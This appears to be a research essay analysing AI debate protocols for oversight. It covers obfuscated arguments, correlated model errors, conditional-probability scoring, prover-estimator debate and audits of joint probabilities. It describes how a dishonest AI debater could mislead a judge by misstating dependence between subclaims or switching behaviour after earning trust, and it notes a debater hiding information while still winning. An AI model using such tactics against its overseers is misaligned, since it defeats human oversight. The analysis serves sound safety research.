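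The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at the same time. This would weaken any defence based on past records, because correlations measured on earlier agents would not reflect the change.

Testing the papers in pairs might not help either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose exactly one of the nine studies is wrong in 52% of cases, exactly two in 37.3%, and exactly five in 10.7%, with every combination of the same size equally likely. Each study is then wrong 20% of the time, and any two are wrong together 4% of the time, as independence predicts. An auditor who tested every pair would therefore find no correlation, even with unlimited data. But the majority is wrong in 10.7% of cases, more than five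 times as often as if all nine were independent.

Language models also seem to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations would predict. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often every model in a group is wrong at once. Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the joint errors of every pair predicted only 2.3%. The excess is plausible, but its size is uncertain, because 17 problems is a small number (the 95% interval for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%) and a mistake in the answer key would also show up as a failure of all 67.

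Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain and correlated subclaims. They argue for this conclusion but report no experiment that tests it. They propose a direct test of how well AI agents predict sets of correlated events.

### Separate authors, same mistakes

A debater might argue that evidence is independent because it comes from different people who never spoke to one another. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this kind of reasoning in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence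 problem, and ran each version on a million test inputs.

The programs were individually very good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers working separately went wrong in the same places. Separate origins therefore don't guarantee independent errors, because the question itself can be a common cause of error.

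Language models have much more in common than those students did. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how several hundred models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, whose questions usually had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer somewhat more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

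*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. Models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Correlation is probably not the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, because weak models also lower a majority vote's accuracy.

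When subclaims are simply true or false, two models that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer, so how often both are wrong on the same subclaim matters more than whether their wrong answers match. Kohli measured this for nine models from seven families, which judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

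The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli tested whether harder pairs caused the shortfall, measuring difficulty by how much human readers disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of it. However, the right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that the models have in common.

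Using models from different developers seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models whose weights are public. They asked how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates w₁ and w₂, and their errors have correlation r, the answer is

w₁w₂ + r√(w₁(1 − w₁)w₂(1 − w₂)).

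Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept a false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, it falls to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern when they read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one method of reading the activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A judge who wants two models to check each other may gain more from choosing accurate models than unrelated ones.

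They also devised a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It cannot catch two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Training models to be consistent would therefore make the check less useful without making their errors more independent.

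The errors in all these studies coincided without anyone intending it. A dishonest debater can search for evidence whose errors coincide, so the measured correlations are a poor guide to those a judge would face in a debate.

### Credit ratings that relied on independence

Financial firms made a similar mistake on a large scale before the 2008 crisis, as Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford explain in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009). A firm can take two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and sell two claims on the pair. The junior claim bears the first loss, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior claim fails only if both do. That happens 1% of the time if the defaults are independent, which makes the senior claim look much safer than either bond, but 10% of the time if the bonds always default together.

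The senior claim works like an argument that needs only one of its two subclaims to hold. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the defaults raises the chance that both bonds default to 1.9%, nearly double the 1% for independent bonds. Each bond still has a 10% chance of defaulting, so a rating agency could have rated every bond correctly and still been badly wrong about the senior claim.

Banks did this with large pools of loans, then pooled the riskier claims from many such deals and divided them up again. Coval and colleagues showed that each round of repackaging magnifies errors in the assumed default rates and correlations, so a modest error can lead to a top rating for a security with a substantial chance of default. Of 30 such securities that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell from the highest rating to "junk". The rating agencies had misjudged the correlations and also underestimated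 how often the underlying mortgages would default. When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers in different regions defaulted together, and the single-loan estimates and the assumptions about dependence failed at the same time.

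## Asking for conditional probabilities

The chain rule of probability turns a joint probability into a product of conditional ones. A debater who states the right conditional probabilities has therefore also stated how the subclaims depend on one another. For four subclaims,

P(all hold) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3),

where the bar means "given that". In the four-step argument of Barnes and Christiano, exactly one step is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. If step 1 is true, the flaw is in one of the other three, so step 2 is true with probability 2/3. If steps 1 and 2 are true, step 3 is true half the time. If the first three are true, step 4 must be false.

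| What the debater says about the steps | Step 1 | Step 2, given 1 | Step 3, given 1–2 | Step 4, given 1–3 | All hold | Total log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is false | 75% | 66.7% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.39 |
| They are independent | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 31.6% | 2.25 |
| They stand or fall together | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | infinite |

The penalties apply when a judge has found out which step is false. The log penalty for the joint statement equals the sum of the penalties for the conditional ones, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The truthful debater gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/4, the debater who claimed independence gave it 10.5%, and the debater who said that the steps stand or fall together gave it zero. Hedging with a 1% chance that the steps are independent would reduce that last debater's penalty to 6.85,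 still almost five times the truthful debater's. Scoring each step separately would give all three debaters an average penalty of 2.25.

Other scoring rules lack this property. *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces* shows that the log score is the only "strongly additive" rule, and that under some common rules the ranking of forecasters depends on whether we score their answers one at a time or jointly. The Brier score is an example. Suppose one debater gives 90% to A and 60% to B given A, another gives 71% to each, and both subclaims turn out true. If we add the penalties for the two answers, the second debater wins, 0.168 to 0.170. If we score the three possible results together (A fails, only A holds, both hold), the first debater wins, 0.351 to 0.372. The log score gives the first debater 0.616 and the second 0.685 either way.

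*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) reports a related advantage of logarithmic rules in betting markets built on scoring rules. When somebody bets on event A given event B, only the logarithmic rules leave the probability of B unchanged.

Full conditional scoring penalizes a lie about dependence, but the penalty can be small. If exactly one of n steps is false, a debater who claims that the steps are independent receives an average extra penalty of (n − 1) log(n/(n − 1)). This is 0.86 for four steps and stays below 1 for any number of steps, yet in a long argument the lie raises the conclusion's apparent probability from zero to about 37%. The judge must also resolve every step to apply the penalty. A judge who resolves only one step per debate cannot score any conditional probability, because that also requires knowing whether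 the condition was true.

### The 2020 rule for dependent answers

In the 2020 protocol, a debater supports a position with a set of questions and answers, and both debaters can give probabilities for those answers. Barnes and Christiano added the rule that both must condition each probability on the earlier answers in the set. In their example, two subclaims, A and B, cannot both be true. Under the rule, the honest debater gives A a probability of 50% and B a probability of 0% given A, instead of 50% for each. The product is zero, which is the correct probability that both are true.

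Under this rule, debaters give one probability for each of the n subclaims, conditional on one pattern of earlier answers. They therefore report n numbers instead of the 2ⁿ − 1 needed to specify a full joint distribution. When an argument requires every subclaim to hold, those n numbers are enough, because their product is the conclusion's probability.

If a conclusion is decided by a majority of subclaims, knowing each subclaim's probability given that the earlier ones are right is not enough to work out how often the majority is wrong. Suppose a debater cites nine studies, giving 80% to the first and 100% to each later one on the condition that the earlier ones are right. These numbers fit a case in which a faulty database makes all nine studies, and so the majority, wrong 20% of the time. They also fit a case in which only the first study is ever wrong, so the majority is always right.

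### When the condition is false

In the example with A and B, exactly one subclaim is false, so A is false half the time. When it is, the judge must decide what to do with the statement that B is 0% likely given A. Barnes and Christiano report no separate test of their rule, so the answer here comes from calculation.

The judge could try to assess B as if A were true, but it can be unclear what that means. Suppose the claim is that a number N is prime, A is "N has no divisor in the lower half of the range", and B is "N has no divisor in the upper half". If the only divisor is in the lower half, a judge who inspects the upper half will find that B is true. The honest debater gave B a 0% probability given A because N is not prime, so if the divisor were not in the lower half, it would have to be in the upper half. To accept that reasoning, the judge has to go back to the evidence that N is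 not prime, which settles the original question without B.

Conditional probability is usually defined as P(A and B)/P(A), which is undefined when P(A) is zero. A judge who has established that A is false therefore has no probability for B given A to compare with the debater's number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* mention an alternative, following Popper and Rényi, that avoids this problem by treating conditional probabilities as basic, but the judge would still have to work out what the number should be.

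Alternatively, the judge could void the score. The statistician Bruno de Finetti treated conditional statements like this in the 1930s. As Baratgin, in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, explains, de Finetti compared "if A, then B" to a bet that somebody wins if both are true and loses if A is true and B is false. If A is false, the bet is off. Voiding keeps the scoring rule proper. If q is the true probability of B given A, and the debater states p, the expected penalty is

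P(A) × [q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0)].

The factor P(A) doesn't depend on p, so the debater still does best by stating q.

A careless judge might ignore the condition and score the debater on whether B is true. The table gives the log penalties for the statement about B when the judge does this and when the judge voids the score instead. The honest debater says 1% instead of 0% here to avoid infinite penalties.

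| | Honest: B given A is 1% | Dishonest: B given A is 99% | Debater who says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B false | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| A false, B true, judge ignores the condition | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| A false, B true, judge voids the score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average if the judge ignores the condition** | 2.31 | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| **Average if the judge voids the score** | 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.35 |

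If the judge voids the score, the honest debater wins easily. A judge who ignores the condition is unwittingly scoring single subclaims again. Honest and dishonest debaters then do equally badly, and both would do better to state 50%, the marginal probability of B.

With more steps, the same mistake favours the dishonest debater outright. In the four-step argument, the last step is true three times out of four, because the flaw is usually somewhere before it. If the judge ignores the condition that the first three steps are true, an honest debater who gives the last step 1% on that condition gets an average penalty of 3.46, while a dishonest debater who gives it 99% gets only 1.16. The mistake doesn't harm a debater defending a sound argument, because all the steps are true and so every condition holds.

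Voiding has its own drawback because the decisive statement is rarely scored. If exactly one of 100 steps is false, the first 99 are all true in only one case in a hundred, so the judge scores the 100th conditional probability once in a hundred debates. The judge also has to do more checks, because it must find out whether the earlier steps are true even though the debate went down only one branch.

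### Why the rule left obfuscated arguments unsolved

Barnes and Christiano included conditioning in their rules and still considered the problem of obfuscated arguments unsolved. Conditioning lets an honest debater say that an argument must contain a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can make the same claim. Suppose the honest debater shows that N is not prime by running a test, and supports the test with two steps: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right. The dishonest debater can give the first step a probability of 50%, and the second 0% given the first. Each debater now claims that the other's argument fails at some step they cannot identify.

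A judge can settle this for two steps by checking both. In a long argument, the penalty for the lie at any one step is tiny. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 true steps, and a dishonest opponent sets the conditional probabilities so that their product, the probability that all the steps hold, is only 1%. The opponent's log penalties total 4.61. If the judge resolves one step at random, the average penalty is 0.0046, which is far too small to distinguish from the judge's own mistakes.

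A debater who defends a false argument of 1,000 steps is just as hard to catch. If exactly one step is false, the right probability for the first step is 99.9%, and both the honest and dishonest debaters give that answer. Halfway through, given that the first 500 steps are true, the honest debater gives 99.8% for the next step, while the dishonest debater, who claims the steps are either all true or all false, gives 100%. Their answers differ widely only near the end, where the condition that all earlier steps are true is almost always false.

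Barnes and Christiano concluded that they could reliably tell the two kinds of argument apart only by checking enough steps to establish that none was wrong. A judge who could check that many steps would hardly need a debate, because both sides could write out their whole argument and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read it through. They had hoped that debaters with clever internal shortcuts could justify conclusions whose full argument would be far too long to write down. They now thought that, if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that could be verified with the same amount of computing power. In their view, human experts have good reason to be 90% confident in far more conclusions than they can support with a written argument that a layperson could check step by step.

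### Conditions that the judge can recreate

A later protocol, "doubly-efficient debate", avoids false conditions by having the judge repeat the disputed step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced it in 2024, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out its rules. The debate concerns a long computation in which some steps are uncertain, such as a question to a person who might answer either way. At each step, debater A states the probability that the result is 1, given the earlier results the step depends on. Both debaters then contribute to a random number that determines the result, and the computation continues.

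Debater B can object at any step. The judge then repeats that step many times, recreating the same earlier results each time so that the condition always holds, and compares how often the outcome occurs with A's stated probability. The number of repetitions depends on K, which measures how strongly small errors in the step probabilities can affect the final answer. With K = 1, and assuming the formula uses natural logarithms, the judge tolerates an error of up to about 0.17 percentage points and needs about 20 million repetitions.

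Only A states probabilities in this protocol, so only A can misstate how one step depends on another, and B can have any such statement checked. Errors smaller than the tolerance still pass the check. They hardly affect the verdict, but Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use them to convey information about an unrelated matter while still winning, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

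The method suits steps whose results vary randomly from one run to the next. It doesn't help with a subclaim that is either true or false, because repeating the question always gives the same answer. The debaters must also write out the whole argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a significant sacrifice compared with debates that follow one branch.

### How prover-estimator debate runs

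Prover-estimator debate goes back to following one branch, and splits the work differently. The prover offers subclaims and never states a probability. The estimator states probabilities and never chooses what to examine. Under the July 2026 rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a question yes or no. The estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches the prover's answer.
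2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator states a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. By the chain rule, this is the same as giving each subclaim a probability conditional on every possible pattern of earlier outcomes.
4. The protocol draws one combination from this distribution and applies the aggregation rule, which gives 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. If the prover bet "too low", the reward is this result minus the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. If the prover bet "too high", the reward is the same difference with the sign reversed, and "about right" earns nothing.
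5. The prover picks one subclaim. Its marginal probability becomes the number to bet on, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. When the debate reaches a statement that the judge can check, the judge's answer takes the place of the drawn result.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last. Under the corrected definition of stability, if every marginal probability is off by at most a small amount, the conclusion is off by at most ρ times that amount.

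The following calculation applies these rules to the "all must hold" arguments from earlier, with ρ = 4. The claim splits only once, and then the judge checks one step. The prover always answers yes and bets "too low".

| Argument | What the estimator states | Prover's reward at the start | From the drawn result | From the judge's check | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, one false | Claim 0%; exactly one step is false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
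| 4 steps, one false | Claim 0%; steps are 75% likely and independent | 0 | 0.079 | 0 | 0.079 |
| 4 steps, all true | Claim 100%; all steps are true | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 4 steps, all true | Claim 0%; exactly one step is false | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 steps, all true | Claim 0%; exactly one step is false | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the top row, a dishonest prover offers an obfuscated argument and earns nothing on average. The estimator can detect that the claim is false but can't identify which step is false, and its probabilities reflect this. The prover then has to bet on a step that the estimator has given a probability of 75%. The step is true 75% of the time, so a bet in either direction has an expected payoff of zero.

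The next row shows why the estimator needs joint probabilities. If an estimator gives the claim a 0% chance of being true, then gives the right marginals for the steps but treats them as independent, its answers for the steps imply a 31.6% chance. The prover gets a larger reward for this inconsistency than for defending a true claim.

The last two rows show whether a dishonest estimator gains by claiming that one step of a sound argument must be false. With four steps, the prover's bet penalizes the lie heavily. With 100 steps, the prover gets only 0.01 instead of 0.0625, so the estimator gains by lying. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is not stable at ρ = 4, so an honest prover cannot count on winning with it.

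Barnes made this objection in her 2025 comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original account of obfuscated arguments, where the difficulty was telling a certain kind of honest argument from its dishonest imitations. A judge could always avoid being misled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject some good ones.

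### Why the estimator need not know the truth

An honest estimator cannot always work out which subclaims are true. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires only that the prover be unable, on average over many questions, to tell the true answers from random draws from the estimator's distribution, a condition they call indistinguishability. Formally, for any test that the prover could carry out on a set of answers, with a result between −1 and 1, the average result on the true answers must differ from the average result on the estimator's draws by less than a small number δ.

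One such test is to pick a subclaim and bet on the direction of the error. If the subclaim's truth were drawn from the estimator's distribution, the stated marginal would be exactly right and every bet on it would average zero. Replacing the draws with the true answers changes that average by less than δ. The same reasoning applies to the comparison between the drawn result and the earlier probability, so the prover can expect less than 2δ from each round.

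What remains is the reward at the start. By the same indistinguishability, the prover earns it about as often as the prover's answers are right. Write s for the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, d for the number of times a claim splits, and η for the sum of the small margins. The prover's average total is then at most

s/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

even if the arguments are unstable. A prover who knows the answers to all the subclaims and has stable arguments can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. Answering correctly therefore pays, as long as η is small compared with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If each of the prover's two requirements fails on at most 1% of questions, and the other margins are set to match, a prover at equilibrium answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly.

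The proof also shows how to build such an estimator. The procedure starts by giving all 2^q combinations the same probability. If the prover has a test that separates the estimator's draws from the truth by δ or more, the procedure shifts the probabilities in the direction the test indicates. It repeats this until no such test is left, which takes at most about 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections. Every correction uses the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. It proves only that a good estimator of limited size exists, and training would have to find it.

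The estimator's strategy depends on the prover's because it has to withstand that particular prover's tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. Li and colleagues consider a guarantee that depends on the opponent much weaker than one in which honesty is the best strategy against any opponent, and they expect training to be less stable as a result. In their own protocol, the debater answers yes or no to each subclaim, and nobody states a probability or a dependence that could be false.

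The guarantee also depends on the two debaters knowing similar things. A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the four-step argument, such a prover could pick the false step, bet that 75% is too high, and gain 0.75 every time. Irving replied that the theory assumes debaters with the same knowledge and heuristics, such as two copies of one model. He wrote that if the prover were a stronger or very different model, we should expect arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

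### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 rules

Under the June 2025 rules, the estimator gave probabilities one subclaim at a time, each conditional on the outcomes already drawn. When the prover picked a subclaim, the debate carried down that subclaim's conditional probability. The July 2026 rules carry down the marginal probability instead.

For example, suppose exactly one of two subclaims, A and B, is false and neither debater knows which. The honest estimator gives A a probability of 50%, then gives B 0% if the draw for A came out true and 100% if it came out false. Under the 2025 rules, the prover could pick B and bet against whichever probability the estimator gave. The draw for A is independent of whether A is actually true, so B is true half the time in either case. The prover would gain 0.5 on average from the judge's check, and the estimator would lose the same amount for stating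 the dependence correctly.

This is the false-condition problem again. The estimator's 0% was correct for B given A, but the judge compared it with whether B was true regardless of A. Under the 2026 rules, the debate carries down B's marginal probability of 50%, and the prover's bet averages zero.

### The cost of stating every combination

To account for dependence between subclaims, the estimator has to represent a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of outcomes, so the bound on its size grows exponentially with q. The bound contains a factor of 2^(2q) in the 2025 version and 2^(3q) in the 2026 version, where the estimator outputs the whole distribution.

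| Subclaims per split | Combinations | Factor in 2025 | Factor in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion | about 1 quintillion |

The bound also grows with 1/η², and η has to be small compared with the honest prover's reward. With ρ = 4 and four levels of splitting, that reward is at least 1/1,024. Setting η to 5% of that minimum multiplies the bound by about another 400 million.

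These figures describe how the bound grows and leave out constant factors, so they don't predict what training a real estimator would require. A language model might represent a simple pattern such as "exactly one subclaim is false" without listing every combination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the number of subclaims per split to stay fixed as questions get longer. They leave open whether the estimator could in principle be much smaller than their bound.

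## What it takes to test a joint statement

A debater can misstate a joint probability as easily as a marginal one, so a judge who demands joint probabilities also needs a way to check them. The judge usually resolves one subclaim per debate, but has to resolve two in the same debate to see whether they fail together. The least demanding audit does this for one random pair per debate. It doubles the judge's work, and if the judge cannot check the subclaims directly, the debaters have to argue two branches instead of one.

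### Two audits of random pairs

Suppose a debater gives every subclaim a 99% chance of being true and says that they fail independently. In fact they share a cause of failure, which makes all of them false in 1% of debates. A judge who checks single subclaims will find about 1% false in either case. But if the judge checks a random pair in each debate, both will be false 1% of the time, and about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the subclaims were independent, both would be false in only one pair out of 10,000, so the judge would expect 0.03 double failures in 300 pairs. Even one double failure is therefore strong evidence against the debater's claim of independence.

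Under a majority rule, a dishonest debater can make this audit harder by having only a bare majority fail. If five of nine studies are wrong together in 1% of debates, both studies in a random pair are among those five only 28% of the time, so the judge needs about 1,080 pairs.

Now suppose that exactly one of an argument's n steps is false, and the debater again claims independence. This time the judge has to notice that two steps are never false together. If the steps were independent, both steps of a random pair would be false once in n² pairs on average. After 3n² pairs, the judge would expect three double failures, with a 5% chance of seeing none. This requires 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 checks, for a 100-step argument, and 300 million pairs for the earlier tree of 10,000 statements.

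Reading the argument takes far less work. A judge who checks all 100 steps of one debate will find the false one. If the judge reads three debates in full and each contains exactly one false step, the judge can also reject the idea that errors are independent, because independent errors would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Checking all 100 steps lets the judge compare every step with every other, which covers 4,950 pairs.

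If the steps are treated as independent, the conclusion looks only 37% likely. To justify a higher probability, the debater has to claim that the flaws come in clusters, and claims of larger clusters are easier to disprove. The table shows how many pairs the judge needs in order to reject each claim with 95% confidence when exactly one of 100 steps is false.

| What the debater says about the 100 steps | Conclusion appears | Pairs needed |
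|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 37% likely | 30,000 |
| Two are false half the time, otherwise none | 50% likely | 30,000 |
| Ten are false one time in ten, otherwise none | 90% likely | 3,300 |
| They stand or fall together | 99% likely | 150 |

The last claim is the easiest to refute, because one pair with a true step and a false step is enough, and 2% of pairs are like that. Testing 150 pairs still takes 300 checks, three times as many as one full reading.

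Testing random pairs can therefore expose a debater who claims that subclaims are independent when they share a failure. It can also expose the crudest lie about exclusive flaws, but a more careful lie would go undetected for thousands of debates.

### Unreliable checks and changing debaters

These calculations assume that the judge never errs. If the judge recognises every false step but also marks 1% of the true ones as false, some double failures will be false alarms. For 100 steps with exclusive flaws, the number of pairs that must be audited to refute a claim of independence then grows from 30,000 to about 390,000. A bias in the judge can also make independent subclaims look dependent.

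The first audit needed little data because failures were rare. If each piece of evidence is only 80% reliable, two independent pieces are both wrong 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.01 raises this to 4.16%, and a judge would need about 165,000 pairs to detect the difference. Yet the same correlation can make a majority vote over very many such pieces wrong in 1.7% of cases (see the earlier table of worst cases).

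Sampling more pieces from each debate greatly reduces the total number of checks needed. If the judge checks 100 random pieces per debate, a bad case is easy to spot because about half of its pieces are wrong instead of a fifth. About 170 debates give a 95% chance of including at least one bad case, for a total of 17,000 checks instead of 330,000.

The audits also assume that the debater behaves the same way in every debate. A debater could earn a good record and then switch, a problem that also weakened the forum note's defence against blind spots. The judge can make switching riskier by choosing at random which debates and pairs to audit, after the debater has committed to the subclaims. If the judge audits one debate in ten, a debater who starts to exploit a shared failure will still get away with nine false conclusions, on average, before the judge sees a double failure.

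### Subclaims that pass every test of pairs

In the earlier example, nine studies passed every test of pairs but could still mislead a majority vote. Three subclaims are enough for the same effect. For example, a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The three subclaims are that the lower switch is up, that the upper switch is up, and that the lamp is on. An electrician can wire the lamp to be on when the switches are in the same position or when they are in different positions.

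| Lower switch | Upper switch | Lamp, first wiring | Lamp, second wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | off | on |
| up | down | on | off |
| down | up | on | off |
| down | down | off | on |

With either wiring, each subclaim is true 50% of the time and each pair is true together 25% of the time, as independence predicts. But the three subclaims are never all true with the first wiring, and they are all true 25% of the time with the second. If they were fully independent, the figure would be 12.5%. Someone who knows the wiring and both switch positions can work out whether the lamp is on, but knowing only one position doesn't help.

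For three subclaims that are each 95% likely, the effect almost vanishes. If every pair is independent, the probability that all three hold lies between 85.5% and 85.75%. In longer arguments it becomes serious again. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be true, and every pair is exactly independent. Both of these patterns fit, if every choice of steps is equally likely:

- Exactly one step is false in 99% of cases, all 100 are false in 0.01%, and none is false in the remaining 0.99%.
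- Two steps are false in 49.5% of cases, one is false in 1%, and none is false in 49.5%.

The conclusion holds about 1% of the time in the first pattern and 49.5% of the time in the second. The first pattern is almost the same as an argument with exclusive flaws, but in rare cases every subclaim fails, which produces double failures at exactly the rate independence predicts. A debater who could arrange this would pass the 30,000-pair audit and any longer one.

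### How large the groups must be

If pairs are not enough, a judge might ask for the joint probabilities of triples, or of groups of ten. *Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion* (Linial and Nisan, 1990) shows how much this helps. Suppose there are n events, and for every group of up to K of them we know the probability that all the events in the group occur together. The paper works out how closely this determines the probability that at least one of the n events occurs. If each event is the failure of one step in an argument, this is the probability that the argument contains a flaw.

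The answer changes when K is around the square root of n. Below that, two arguments can agree on every group and still differ in their flaw probability by a factor of order n/K². Above it, the remaining uncertainty shrinks exponentially in K/√n. Linial and Nisan also give an explicit limit on the factor,

((λᴷ + 1)/(λᴷ − 1))², where λ = (√n + 1)/(√n − 1).

For an argument of 100 steps, it gives these values:

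| Largest group | Probabilities to state | Flaw probabilities differ by a factor of at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 79 million | 4.7 |
| 10 | 19 trillion | 1.7 |
| 20 | about 7 × 10²⁰ | 1.07 |

In the top row, the marginals are correct but the dependence is unknown, so the chance of a flaw can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Even with groups of ten, the square root of the number of subclaims, one argument might still have a flaw 50% of the time and another 86%. A debater couldn't list 19 trillion numbers but could describe a simple pattern that lets the judge calculate them.

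The threshold comes from polynomial approximation. By symmetry, only the number of failures matters. From groups of up to K subclaims, a judge can calculate the average of a polynomial of degree up to K in that number. The judge wants a polynomial that is 0 when there are no failures and close to 1 for any number of failures from 1 to n. The best polynomials for this are closely related to Chebyshev polynomials and need a degree of about √n.

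These are worst cases over every possible kind of dependence. *Computing the probability of intersection* (2025) shows that groups of a size proportional to the logarithm of n suffice if the dependence between events meets a strict condition. This is a stronger form of the condition in the Lovász Local Lemma, a theorem about unlikely events that each depend on only a few others. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) gives a version of the lemma that applies if each failure has a probability of at most p, depends on at most d others, and p(d + 1) is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Exclusive flaws fail even this weaker condition, because each of n flaws has a probability of 1/n and depends on all n − 1 others, so p(d + 1) equals 1. The judge would also have to know which subclaims depend on which, and a debater can lie about that too.

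*Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion for Arbitrary Symmetric Functions* (Sherstov, 2009) solved the same problem for any other aggregation rule where the conclusion depends only on how many subclaims hold, such as "most must hold".

### Whether the stated probabilities fit together

A judge can sometimes catch a liar without checking any subclaims, by finding probabilities that contradict one another. Suppose a debater gives each of three subclaims a 50% chance of being true and each pair a 10% chance of both being true. Each pair is possible on its own. In 100 cases, A would be true without B in 40, B without A in 40, both in 10 and neither in 10. But the three pair probabilities cannot all hold if each subclaim has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one subclaim is true is at least the sum of the three individual probabilities minus the sum of the three pair probabilities, which is 150%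 − 30%, or 120%. The pair probabilities would have to average at least 16.7% to be consistent with the 50% figures.

No fast general method is known for finding such contradictions among many subclaims. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. The problem remains NP-complete even when every statement concerns at most two subclaims.

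Their proof translates a colouring puzzle into probabilities, which an exam timetable can illustrate. A school has three exam slots, and courses that share students cannot share a slot. For each course, a debater offers three subclaims, one for each slot, and gives each a probability of 1/3. The debater also gives a joint probability of zero to every pair of subclaims that would put one course in two slots or two clashing courses in the same slot.

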